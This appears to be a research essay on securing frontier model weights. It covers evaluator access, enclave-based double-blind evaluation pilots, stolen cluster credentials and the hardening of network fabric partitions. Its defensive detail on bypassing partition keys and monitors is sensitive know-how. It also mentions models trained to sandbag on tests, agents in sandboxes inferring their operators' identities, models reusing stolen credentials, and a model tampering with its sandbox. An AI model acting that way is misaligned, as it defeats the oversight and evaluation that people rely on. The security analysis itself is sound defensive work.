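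Thorough tests, especially long runs by AI agents, also take time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that Apollo, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Keeping access short does little for security, because a thief could copy out a terabyte of weights in 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second.

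### Whose machines the tests run on today

Most outside testing seems to leave the weights with the developer. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided "access and tokens". METR's June 2026 progress report mentions a task in which agents tried to hack METR's own infrastructure, so at least part of that test must have involved METR's systems. METR probably runs the agents' tools itself and sends each step to the developer's servers, which run the model.

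The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also has its own research platform. In April 2026 it described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox there. Despite precautions by the institute, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a developer hosts the model behind such an agent, whatever the agent reads passes through the developer's servers, so the developer could learn the same information.

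The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (stephenvantran, 2026). *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) uses the term "deep system access" for the access that developers gave the British and American institutes in 2025. That could mean running code on the developers' clusters or using an interface with the safety filters turned off.

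A few evaluators work directly with the weights. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has been given an unprotected copy of frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

### Four arrangements

The table assumes that the developer owns the hardware in the first three arrangements.

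| Arrangement | What the evaluator could copy | What the developer could see | Where the risk to the weights lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | Answers and, with deeper access, clues to the model's design | Every prompt and answer | Identity, if someone steals the evaluator's account; also an interface that returns too much |
| Evaluator code in an isolated job on the cluster | Anything the job can read, including the weights if it loads them | The code, tests and results | Storage and identity if the weights are outside the job; no layer helps if they are inside |
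| A dedicated set of machines | Any weights loaded there, but nothing else on the cluster | The code, tests and results | Network and storage connections out of the set |
| A hardware enclave | Only the results that both sides agree to release | Only the results that both sides agree to release | The host: its chips and the software inside the enclave |

An interface protects the weights best of the first three options because it sends out answers rather than files. But this protection weakens as the interface returns more information. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which word probabilities revealed details of a model's architecture, and they warn that access to activations and gradients (the signals used to adjust weights in training) might let an evaluator recover some weights. Fine-tuning through an interface also creates another model to protect, and a thief might prefer it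 to the original if the evaluator has trained it to stop refusing.

Activations are also the best reason to run an evaluator's code on the cluster, because there are so many of them. Suppose a model with one terabyte of weights has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, a piece of text about the length of a word. Its activations take up 2 megabytes per token, so a million tokens produce 2 terabytes, twice the size of the weights. Under RAND's cap of 10 gigabytes a year for a model of that size, the evaluator could export the activations for only 5,000 tokens. It makes more sense to analyse them on the cluster and export a short summary.

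The developer can let outside evaluators share the hardware by running two separate jobs. One holds the weights and runs the model, and the other runs the evaluator's code and receives activations over a single controlled connection. Job isolation then protects the weights from the evaluator's code much as it protects them from a compromised experiment. If the evaluator's code loads the weights itself, it has the same access to them as a malicious package in a training job, and only limits on what leaves the job can protect them.

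Dedicated machines avoid the risks of shared hosts and a shared fabric, and they are fairly cheap. Holding one terabyte of weights takes at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which means two hosts of eight. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, renting both hosts for four weeks would cost about $32,000. A serious evaluation would need more capacity, but even ten times that cost is small for a company that trains frontier models.

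Someone other than the developer could also own the machines. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, describes a trusted third party that receives both the model and the tests. This would hide the tests from the developer but put another copy of the weights at an organisation that might be easier to steal from.

### Keeping the tests from the developer

The developer has good reason to distrust the evaluator's code. Even if the evaluator is honest, an attacker may have compromised its laptops or packages. Ordinary job isolation tools handle untrusted code fairly well.

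Evaluators worry that the developer will read their tests. Test questions often end up in training data by accident, which makes later scores meaningless. Xu and colleagues, whom Trask and colleagues cite, found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A developer could also cheat on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of training a model to underperform on particular tests, or to behave safely only on them. A company might be tempted to do this if a bad result would delay a release.

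Job isolation does nothing about this, because the developer's own administrators can read the memory of the evaluator's job. They could also give the evaluator a different model from the one the company plans to release. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help only if the evaluator trusts the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many technical proposals also favor the model's owner, because they protect the owner but let it see the audit.

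Companies also influence evaluations in ways no hardware can prevent. Participants in METR's pilot could redact what they had shared, and could withdraw silently until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

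### How an enclave hides both sides

A hardware enclave is a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so the machine's owner can't read it. As the enclave starts, the hardware records a hash of each layer of software and signs the record with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of software they trust.

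The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the tests only after this step, both over encrypted connections. The code runs after both sides have approved it. When it finishes, the enclave releases the agreed results, and the operator shuts the enclave down.

The approval step is awkward because the developer's code for running the model may be as secret as the weights, and the evaluator may want to hide its method. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side doesn't need to read the hidden code.

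The developer and the evaluator must still agree on which results may leave the cluster. If the evaluator asks for activations, encrypting the memory doesn't make them any safer to hand over.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the tiny first pilot, which the non-profit ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They tested GPT-2, an old public model used in place of Anthropic's own, on five rows of a biology dataset. Neither side had a real secret at stake, and the evaluators could still see the model's architecture.

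The next pilot used a proprietary model and private tests. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave with a single NVIDIA H100 accelerator. The evaluation institute AVERI tested it with prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content.

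This is progress, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here Google provided the cloud and owned the model, and its services also signed and verified the record of what was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on Google for signing and verification. They also report that some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

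The pilot was a weaker test of whether an enclave can protect weights. The weights never left Google's own cloud, and the published account describes prompts and answers, which an evaluator could also have exchanged through an interface. It doesn't describe an evaluator fine-tuning the model or reading its activations, tasks for which an enclave might offer the developer more than an interface does.

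The pilot ran on a single accelerator, but a terabyte of weights would need at least two hosts, and an enclave spread across them would also have to encrypt the data that the fabric carries between them. Trask and colleagues list this as their next step. They put the computing overhead at under 5 percent, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA post, and say the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

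They also speculate that an enclave would halt immediately if a model tampered with its own sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. That seems optimistic, since they say the hardware measures software as it loads and warn that an administrator with a login could change the code afterwards.

CAISI is now working on similar methods with OpenMined, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

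### Government evaluators inside companies

More outsiders will probably get access soon. On 3 December 2026 the White House's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies involved as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord behind the deadline is nonbinding, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). Less than a month is very little time to design secure access for auditors who need more than documents and an interface.

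The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would go further by embedding government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

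Hashim and colleagues don't mention security rules for the evaluators, and neither does the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such rules would have to specify whether an embedded evaluator gets a staff account, who vets them and whether they may bring their own code. An evaluator with a staff account is an insider, so the developer could use the same controls as for its own researchers. The government could at least require a security clearance, which a company can't issue.

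An earlier Senate bill took a riskier approach than embedding evaluators, which doesn't require giving the government copies of the weights. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they withheld anything it requested, including the weights, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. If the programme asked for the files themselves, the government would hold copies from several companies, and a thief would need to break into only one place to steal them all.

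The choice between public and private evaluators also affects security. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. They could also leave fewer organisations to secure. But one agency with access to all five developers would be an attractive target for a foreign state.

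### Are evaluators the best case for job isolation?

Outside evaluators resemble the customers for whom cloud providers built job isolation. They come from another organisation, have a defined task and leave after a few weeks. The developer can separate them completely without disrupting its researchers' work, and can delete everything they used when the test ends.

A cloud customer brings its own data and wants the provider to keep other customers away from it. An evaluator instead comes to examine the developer's most valuable file, the model weights, and also wants to keep the developer out of its job. If the weights are inside that job, isolating it from other jobs neither protects them from the evaluator nor keeps the developer out.

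Compromised experiments are a stronger reason to isolate jobs than outside evaluators are. A developer runs far too many experiments to give each its own machines, so it has to share the hardware and isolate the jobs. There are few evaluators, and most of them can use an interface or a small dedicated set of machines. Job isolation is most useful for those who need to process activations on a large scale, and only if a separate job holds the weights.

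## Does an attacker with cluster credentials bypass the isolation anyway?

Compromised experiments may be the best reason to isolate jobs, but an attacker who steals the login of a researcher who is allowed to read the frontier weights doesn't need to compromise an experiment. The attacker can sign in and submit a job that opens a checkpoint. The scheduler finds free hosts for the job, gives it its own fabric partition and keeps every other job out. The isolation works as designed, but the attacker still gets a copy of the weights.

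The main objection to job isolation, and a good one, is that an attacker with stolen credentials may be able to bypass it. Stealing a password or token usually takes less skill than finding an unknown flaw in a hypervisor. A valid login also looks like ordinary work, so it sets off fewer alarms than an exploit. The boundaries may do little to stop such an attacker, because the systems that set them accept commands from anyone with the right credentials. A developer could therefore spend months partitioning the network fabric to close a route that a sensible attacker wouldn't use.

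Recent events fit the objection. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. OpenAI's models also relied partly on stolen credentials in July.

"Cluster credentials" can mean anything from a token that submits one job to an account that administers the whole cluster. Whether fabric partitions stop an attacker depends on which of these credentials the attacker has.

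### Six credentials a thief might steal

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | Do fabric partitions still bind? |
|---|---|---|
| One user's job rights | Start jobs and open files as that user | Yes |
| Rights over a team's jobs | Enter, change or replace any of the team's jobs | Between teams, but not within the team |
| Host administrator | Read the memory of every job on those hosts, and take any credentials the jobs hold | Yes, if the operator has hardened the fabric |
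| Cluster administrator | Start a job as any user, on any host | Usually not, because the scheduler can often change partitions |
| Fabric manager | Put any host in any partition | No |
| Storage or secrets administrator | Read stored files, or the keys and passwords for other systems | Yes, but the thief may not need to cross them |

An attacker who can submit jobs as one user is in much the same position as hostile code in that user's experiment. Hostile code can run only until the experiment ends, but the attacker can keep submitting small jobs to look for open directories.

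Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, and a company may give each team one. Anyone who may start containers in a namespace can normally run them under any service account there. If a team has one account for its experiments and another for a job that reads frontier weights, an attacker with the team's rights could use either. Separate accounts therefore provide little protection unless the developer puts the frontier job in its own namespace.

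Partitions are most useful against an attacker who has broken out of a container and gained root on the host. On a well-configured fabric, the attacker can't make that host exchange traffic with hosts in other partitions. Partitions don't protect memory on the host itself, though, so frontier jobs need hosts of their own.

A cluster administrator can start a job as a user who is allowed to read the weights, and the file store will treat the job's requests as legitimate. The same account often controls the fabric too. When the scheduler gives each job a partition automatically, as NVIDIA's Slurm scripts can, some part of the scheduling system must hold a credential for the fabric manager, and anyone who takes over the scheduler can use it. Automatic partitions are probably more reliable than ones set by hand, but they make the fabric's security depend on the scheduler's. An administrator who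 wants to steal the weights can do all of this with their own account.

A thief with a fabric manager's credential can remove the partitions but can't open any files with it. They can put an experiment host into the frontier job's partition, but they still need a memory key or a flaw in the software there to read anything. A storage administrator's credential is more useful for stealing weights because the thief can copy the checkpoints directly, with every partition still in place, unless someone else holds the encryption keys. A secrets administrator may have those keys and perhaps the fabric manager's password.

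The secrets administrator's and the cluster administrator's credentials are therefore the worst ones to lose to someone trying to steal weights. The storage administrator's come next, followed in order by the fabric manager's, a host administrator's, a team's and a single user's. That order depends on details such as who may read the weights. A thief with the login of a researcher who has read access needs nothing else to open them, even if that researcher has very few other rights.

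A flaw in the identity system can also let an attacker with a low-privilege login act as a user with more access. The UK's AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform. It found a misconfiguration in its cloud environment that let malicious users impersonate others.

### Does root on a host override the partition keys?

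NVIDIA claims in a blog post on InfiniBand security that the network cards and switches enforce the keys in hardware, so "even root access on a compromised server can't override them". The company is more careful in a guide to NICo, its software for setting up hosts and partitions, where it warns that "partition guarantees rest on a properly hardened UFM and subnet manager". UFM (Unified Fabric Manager) is the product administrators use to control the subnet manager.

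Both statements can be true, but the first holds only if the operator has done the hardening. NVIDIA's security guide gives a sense of the work involved. Only the subnet manager and the hardware should have the management key that protects a card's partition table. But in the most permissive setting, the card answers requests for its port information without checking the key, and the answer includes the key. An attacker who got the key this way could try to rewrite the table.

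A card can also stop enforcing the key, which lets a new subnet manager take over if the current one fails. After receiving a wrong key, the card reports it and waits a set time for the subnet manager to respond. If no response comes, the card drops the protection. An attacker who could disable the subnet manager for long enough might exploit this. Setting the waiting time to zero makes the card wait forever, so it keeps enforcing the key.

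Partition keys don't apply to the packets that configure the network, either. An attacker with root could pose as the subnet manager and send these packets. NVIDIA's defences include a firewall in the network card's firmware that stops the host from sending them. Secure Host stops someone with root from switching that firewall off. NVIDIA recommends Secure Host for cloud providers whose customers have root on physical machines.

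The claim about root is too strong for a fabric without these settings. Oracle's finding that root can change a card's identifier also suggests this. A developer with a cluster to itself could easily skip the hardening, because NVIDIA presents much of it as protection against cloud tenants. But a compromised experiment with root has the same control over its host as a hostile tenant with root.

### A stolen login for the fabric manager

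None of this hardening helps much if the attacker can log in to UFM with administrator rights. The attacker can then use the subnet manager to change the partitions, and the cards accept the change because it comes with the right key.

NICo has a partial defence, a background monitor that compares the partitions on the fabric with NICo's own records, every 60 seconds by default, and corrects differences. If a thief logs in to UFM and adds an experiment host to the frontier job's partition, the host should lose its access within about a minute. The monitor also counts hosts that are in the wrong partition, and NVIDIA tells operators to investigate immediately if the count is above zero.

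Even in one minute, a host receiving 200 gigabits per second can take in 1.5 terabytes, which could be a full set of frontier weights. The thief would need to have prepared a way to read the other host's memory, which is hard. The alert is probably more valuable than the automatic correction, because defenders learn from it that someone has the fabric manager's credentials.

The thief might also avoid the correction by creating a partition whose key is outside the ranges that NICo manages, since the monitor removes hosts only from partitions within those ranges. A login to NICo itself would be even more useful to the thief, because NICo would record a change made there and the monitor would then apply it to the fabric.

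NICo limits who can make such changes by separating operators from tenants. Operators control the connection to UFM, while tenants create partitions and attach their own machines to them. When a tenant attaches a machine, NICo checks that the partition belongs to the same tenant. This works well for separating cloud customers, but if an AI developer sets itself up as a single tenant, it owns every partition, so the check doesn't separate experiments from the frontier run. A thief with the tenant's rights could then attach an experiment's machine to the frontier partition with an ordinary request. The developer can prevent this by making frontier training and experiments separate tenants, with separate logins.

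The UFM password also needs protection. NICo follows good practice by reading it from a secrets store instead of a configuration file. But if the same store also serves ordinary jobs, an attacker who takes it over gets the password and can control the partitions. This risk is plausible, since OpenAI's models read hundreds of secrets from one store in July.

### Adding an administrator's credential to the calculation

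In the earlier example with three routes, isolating the fabric cut the attacker's chance of reaching the weights from 0.31 to 0.24. That example left out stolen administrator credentials. Suppose there is also one credential that opens everything, and the attacker has a chance *q* of stealing it. If the theft is independent of the other routes, the total is:

1 − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the total from the earlier example, with or without fabric isolation.

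| Chance of stealing the credential | Total without fabric isolation | Total with fabric isolation | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.7 |

The last column is calculated from unrounded figures. Each reduction is (1 − *q*) times the original 6.9 points, because fabric isolation matters only when the attacker fails to steal the credential. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the benefit. The benefit disappears only if the attacker is certain to get the credential, but at *q* = 0.9 it is too small to justify much work.

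The calculation's least realistic assumption is probably that *q* is fixed. Many attackers start without an administrator's credential. They break into a minor system and look for a better credential from there, as the intruders at the Sands Hotel did. Isolation removes some of the places they can look.

Suppose isolation also keeps experiments away from the machines where administrators log in, and this lowers *q* from 0.6 to 0.45. The total then falls from 0.72 to 0.58, about five times the reduction from closing the fabric route alone. The 0.45 is invented, like the other figures, and a network boundary doesn't protect an administrator who types a password into a fake login page. But if stolen credentials are the main danger, the value of isolation depends mostly on how many credentials it keeps out of an intruder's reach.

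### The European supercomputer break-ins of 2020

In May 2020 intruders broke into nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres, with cases in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the intruders used SSH credentials stolen from academic users. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the response team of the European Grid Infrastructure, a network of research computing centres, described the attacker as "hopping from one victim to another". The security company Cado Security pointed out that the attack could spread easily because researchers commonly have accounts at several centres.

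Many of these centres were more separate than two jobs on one cluster could be. They belonged to different organisations, often in different countries, and did not share a network fabric. The intruders still moved from one centre to the next because users' keys worked at both. This is the best evidence for the objection that an attacker with credentials can bypass isolation.

James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to the attack, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) why SSH was so helpful to the intruders. One file in a user's home directory lists the machines the user has connected to, and another can contain the user names, keys and gateways for reaching them. An administrator can see a user's public key but can't tell whether a passphrase protects the matching private key. If an AI developer mounts home directories in every job, hostile code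 could use the same files to find other machines to attack.

But the stolen logins gave the intruders only an ordinary user's rights, and they needed an exploit to become root. Davenport thinks it was a zero-day, and he writes that people outside classified circles still don't know how it worked. So the limits on ordinary accounts did force the intruders to use more than stolen logins, but they had the exploit they needed.

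Bath was also slow to find out. Davenport dates the attack on Balena from 3 May, but the first warning reached his colleagues late on 11 May, in an email about problems at other British supercomputers. On 12 May the team found that one account had onward access to Balena, and it temporarily stopped outgoing connections. Only on the afternoon of 13 May, 40 hours after the warning, did the team conclude that intruders had compromised Balena and take it offline. Spam filters had caught some of the emails about the incident. Balena returned to service on 22 May, although nobody at Bath knew what the exploit was.

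INCIBE reports that the intruders used the machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage, and by 19 May his team had no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything. Bath's policy was to keep sensitive data off Balena, so there was little to steal. On a cluster with frontier weights, ten days would have been plenty of time to copy them.

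### What studies of segmentation have measured

Companies use a related measure, microsegmentation, on their office networks. They put a firewall around each small group of machines and allow only the connections those machines need. Researchers have seldom measured how much this helps. In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) found only one earlier attempt to quantify the overall effect, and it timed attackers in a simulated network.

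Basta and colleagues modelled two real networks, a university's with 300 hosts and a life-care organisation's with 238. They modelled each one with its segmentation rules and again as a flat network, where any host can contact any other. For the university, they also used a scan of software flaws to build an attack graph, which maps the sequences of steps an intruder could use to take over a machine.

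| Measure | Network | Flat | Segmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of hosts that may communicate directly | University | 90,000 | 4,045 |
| Pairs of hosts that may communicate directly | Life-care | 56,644 | 3,007 |
| Pairs with some route between them, through other hosts if necessary | University | 100% | 94.4% |
| Pairs with some route between them, through other hosts if necessary | Life-care | 100% | 72.7% |
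| Shortest attack paths | University | About 1.6 million | 3,455 |
| Average steps on those paths | University | 5 | 10 |
| Steps on the very shortest | University | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated risk that an attacker runs code on one sample host | University | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Segmentation cut the number of attack paths by more than 99 percent, but an attacker needs only one. The easiest attack still takes two steps, and 265 of the 359 two-step attacks remain. Most hosts can still reach each other through intermediaries, partly because management services such as backup and the central login directory connect to so many machines. The estimated risk across the university network fell by an average of 20 percent. That is probably the most useful figure in the paper, but the abstract omits it and reports improvements of 60 to 90 percent instead.

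Even the 20 percent may be too high, because the comparison is with a network that has no internal restrictions, and few large organisations have a network that open. Nobody attacked either network, and both were ordinary enterprise networks, not GPU clusters. One of the four authors works at ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation, and the paper names its product as an example of those on the market. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent repeat. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026) still cites the paper as showing that segmentation significantly lowers vulnerability to attack, without mentioning these limits.

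The study also barely covers stolen credentials. Its risk estimate depends on how severe each software flaw is and how easily an attacker can reach it, but a thief with an administrator's password doesn't need a flaw. The firewalls take their rules from a central management system, so anyone who controls that system can remove the segmentation, as with InfiniBand's subnet manager. The results do suggest first protecting the administrator logins for services that remain connected to almost everything after segmentation, since those logins would be very useful to a thief.

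### The UK tests of December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested a more capable kind of attacker on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and published the results on 1 December. The network had gone through threat modelling and a security design review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every run they completed, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

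The conditions mostly favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. The models had no login credentials, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This made the test less like a real attack but didn't clearly help either side, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search through.

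The models had no stolen login at the start, so the tests don't directly support the credentials objection. They suggest that a capable attacker with a foothold will eventually get through fairly good defences if nobody responds, but they can't show whether a security team would have caught the models. The next version of the range will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold. The second test should be more informative about isolation between jobs, because a compromised experiment gives an attacker a foothold.

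The tests also show how quickly the delay from defences can shrink as models improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to compromise the network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours against the same defences, little more than a third as long.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, reports Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said that the attackers are not exploiting new weaknesses, but that AI makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

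### Separate administrators for the boundary

A developer can limit what an attacker can do with cluster credentials by making sure that no single credential gives access to everything. The people who administer the boundary around frontier jobs should not also run the rest of the cluster. The boundary administrators' logins shouldn't work from ordinary research machines, and their passwords shouldn't be in a secrets store that jobs use.

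The scheduler can keep automatic control of experiment partitions, but only a separate system should be able to change the frontier partition or issue an identity that may read the weights. The account that NICo uses on UFM needs permission to create, change and delete partitions in general, so this separation takes some engineering. A small service between NICo and UFM could refuse any request concerning the frontier partition, or frontier jobs could have their own fabric with its own manager. Either would be inconvenient if the frontier partition changed every hour, but a large training run can keep the same hosts for weeks.

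In the calculation above, a thief had a 0.2 chance of stealing one all-powerful credential, and the total with fabric isolation was 0.39. If the thief instead needs two credentials, with an independent 0.2 chance of stealing each, the chance of getting both is 0.04 and the total falls to 0.27. Splitting the credential lowers the total by about twice as much as isolating the fabric did. It also makes fabric isolation slightly more valuable, since fewer attackers can bypass it.

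The two thefts may well not be independent. In a small infrastructure team, the same engineer may hold both credentials on one laptop. If a thief who gets the first credential has a 50% chance of getting the second, the total probability is 0.32 instead of 0.27. An emergency account with full access would bypass the split between credentials, so the developer has to guard that account at least as carefully as the weights.

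### Delay and detection

Isolation also adds steps to an attack, which gives defenders more chances to notice it. In the university network that Basta and colleagues modelled, segmentation doubled the average attack from five steps to ten. If each step independently has a 10 percent chance of setting off an alert, the chance of at least one alert rises from 41 percent to 65 percent. An attacker who finds a two-step path that remains after segmentation has only a 19 percent chance of setting off an alert. Steps that use valid credentials are harder to spot, and if each has only a 2 percent chance of setting off an alert, going from five steps to ten raises the total chance from 10 percent to 18 percent.

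If isolation doubled GPT-6.2 Astra's median time from 15.4 hours to about 31, the delay would change the outcome only for a security team that needs between 15 and 31 hours to notice and stop an attack. A team that needs two hours would stop the attack anyway. Bath's team would still have been too late, since 40 hours passed between its first warning and the shutdown. With GPT-6 Astra as the attacker, the same isolation would have helped teams that needed between 43 and 85 hours. As attackers get faster, isolation helps slower security teams less, so a developer that relies on delay has to keep shortening its response.

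Alerts on changes to the boundary are probably the best way to do that. Moving an experiment's host into the frontier partition, or adding a name to the list of people who may read the weights, should be rare enough for someone to check every case as it happens. The developer can also hold such a change until the person responsible has confirmed it by phone. These checks could catch a thief who has to change the boundary before reaching the weights, but only if the alerts go to people whose accounts the thief doesn't control. They won't catch a thief whose stolen login already gives access to the weights.

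## How finely should a developer separate its own jobs?

Alerts on boundary changes are useful only if such changes are rare, which depends on how many boundaries the developer draws. Boundaries change hundreds of times a day if every job has its own, while a single boundary around the weights might change once a week.

A developer has roughly three options. It can put a boundary around every job, sort jobs into a few classes that run on separate machines, or draw one boundary around everything that touches the weights. Fine boundaries limit what an intruder can reach, but the developer has to keep them all correct. Coarse boundaries are easier to check, but they reserve machines that may sit idle.

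### Google's workload security rings

Czapiński and Wolafka explain how Google sorts the jobs in its data centres into classes, which they call workload security rings. They wanted to avoid mixing very different jobs on one machine, where a single kernel flaw could expose them all. Giving each type of job its own machines would prevent this but leave many machines partly idle.

In the simplest version there are three classes:

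- Sensitive jobs are critical to the company or have broad access to sensitive data, such as customers' files. They must run programs that Google can trace back to peer-reviewed code.
- Hardened jobs are less critical. They either pass the same check on their code and handle no untrusted data, or run in a sandbox. They also may not start new jobs on other machines.
- Unhardened jobs are all the rest, including experiments and untrusted code.

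Someone has to judge which jobs are sensitive, and Czapiński and Wolafka admit that the line is somewhat arbitrary. Whether a job is hardened depends only on the controls it has in place, so software can assign that status automatically.

Google divides its machines into a trusted and an untrusted pool. Sensitive jobs run only on trusted machines and unhardened jobs only on untrusted ones, so an unhardened experiment that exploits a kernel flaw never shares a machine with a sensitive job. Hardened jobs can run in either pool.

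An intruder who controls an unhardened job might take over its machine, along with any hardened job running there. If the hardened job could start new jobs, the intruder could use its identity to start one on a trusted machine and attack the sensitive jobs from there. The ban on starting new jobs mostly closes this gap by keeping the intruder in the untrusted pool.

Hardened jobs are there to keep the machines busy when sensitive jobs need less capacity, for example at night. The more hardened work there is, the less often Google has to move machines between pools.

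Moving a machine to another pool takes a lot of work. Google has to clear all jobs off it first, and may then have to reboot it and reinstall its software so that an intruder can't leave anything behind for the next pool. Google therefore rebalances the pools only about once a week, which evens out differences in demand between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. If demand jumps in the meantime, engineers can temporarily lift the scheduling rules, but this raises the risk of lateral movement. An intruder who can submit many jobs might try to cause such a jump.

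By June 2026 Google had four classes. The new one, foundational, covers the few services that the security of all Google's products depends on, such as identity management. These services run on dedicated machines. At an AI developer, the scheduler, the fabric manager and the secrets store would probably belong in this class.

The rings fit research on frontier models less well. Google's sensitive jobs run reviewed code, while a researcher working on frontier weights may want to run code written that morning. Czapiński and Wolafka give fine-tuning model parameters as an example of an experiment that the code check would slow down too much. If the model is a frontier model, that job is both sensitive and unhardened, so it isn't allowed in either pool. The developer must either review the code or let unreviewed code run on machines that hold weights. Google's newer account avoids this problem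 by describing such experiments as having no sensitive data.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for much stricter isolation of the weights. It is designed to defend against the strongest state attackers and does not describe what developers do now. It is mainly meant for a company whose models carry out most of its AI research.

The research network is cut off from the internet and every other outside network. It can span several sites, including offices, over encrypted links. It contains one or more weight enclaves, which hold the most capable models and the systems that need direct access to them. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) take place in an enclave.

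An enclave runs only signed code, so nobody may write code interactively there. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. Code that a model writes for its own experiments runs outside the enclave, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. The model can therefore design an experiment without its untested code running beside the weights. Less dangerous models can also run outside the enclave.

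Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could get around this by exchanging their updates once a day on physical media.

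The design separates jobs less finely inside an enclave, where the weights are kept, than outside it. Protection within an enclave comes mostly from checks on code, so a malicious package that passed those checks might reach every model there. A developer could limit the damage by building several enclaves and keeping its newest model in a separate one, but each enclave would need its own machines and staff.

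The draft leaves much of the design unsettled, including whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether developers can check the sequence of operations in interpretability work well enough to rule out a leak. Current accelerators also lack some of the hardware protection the design calls for.

### Separation on supercomputers

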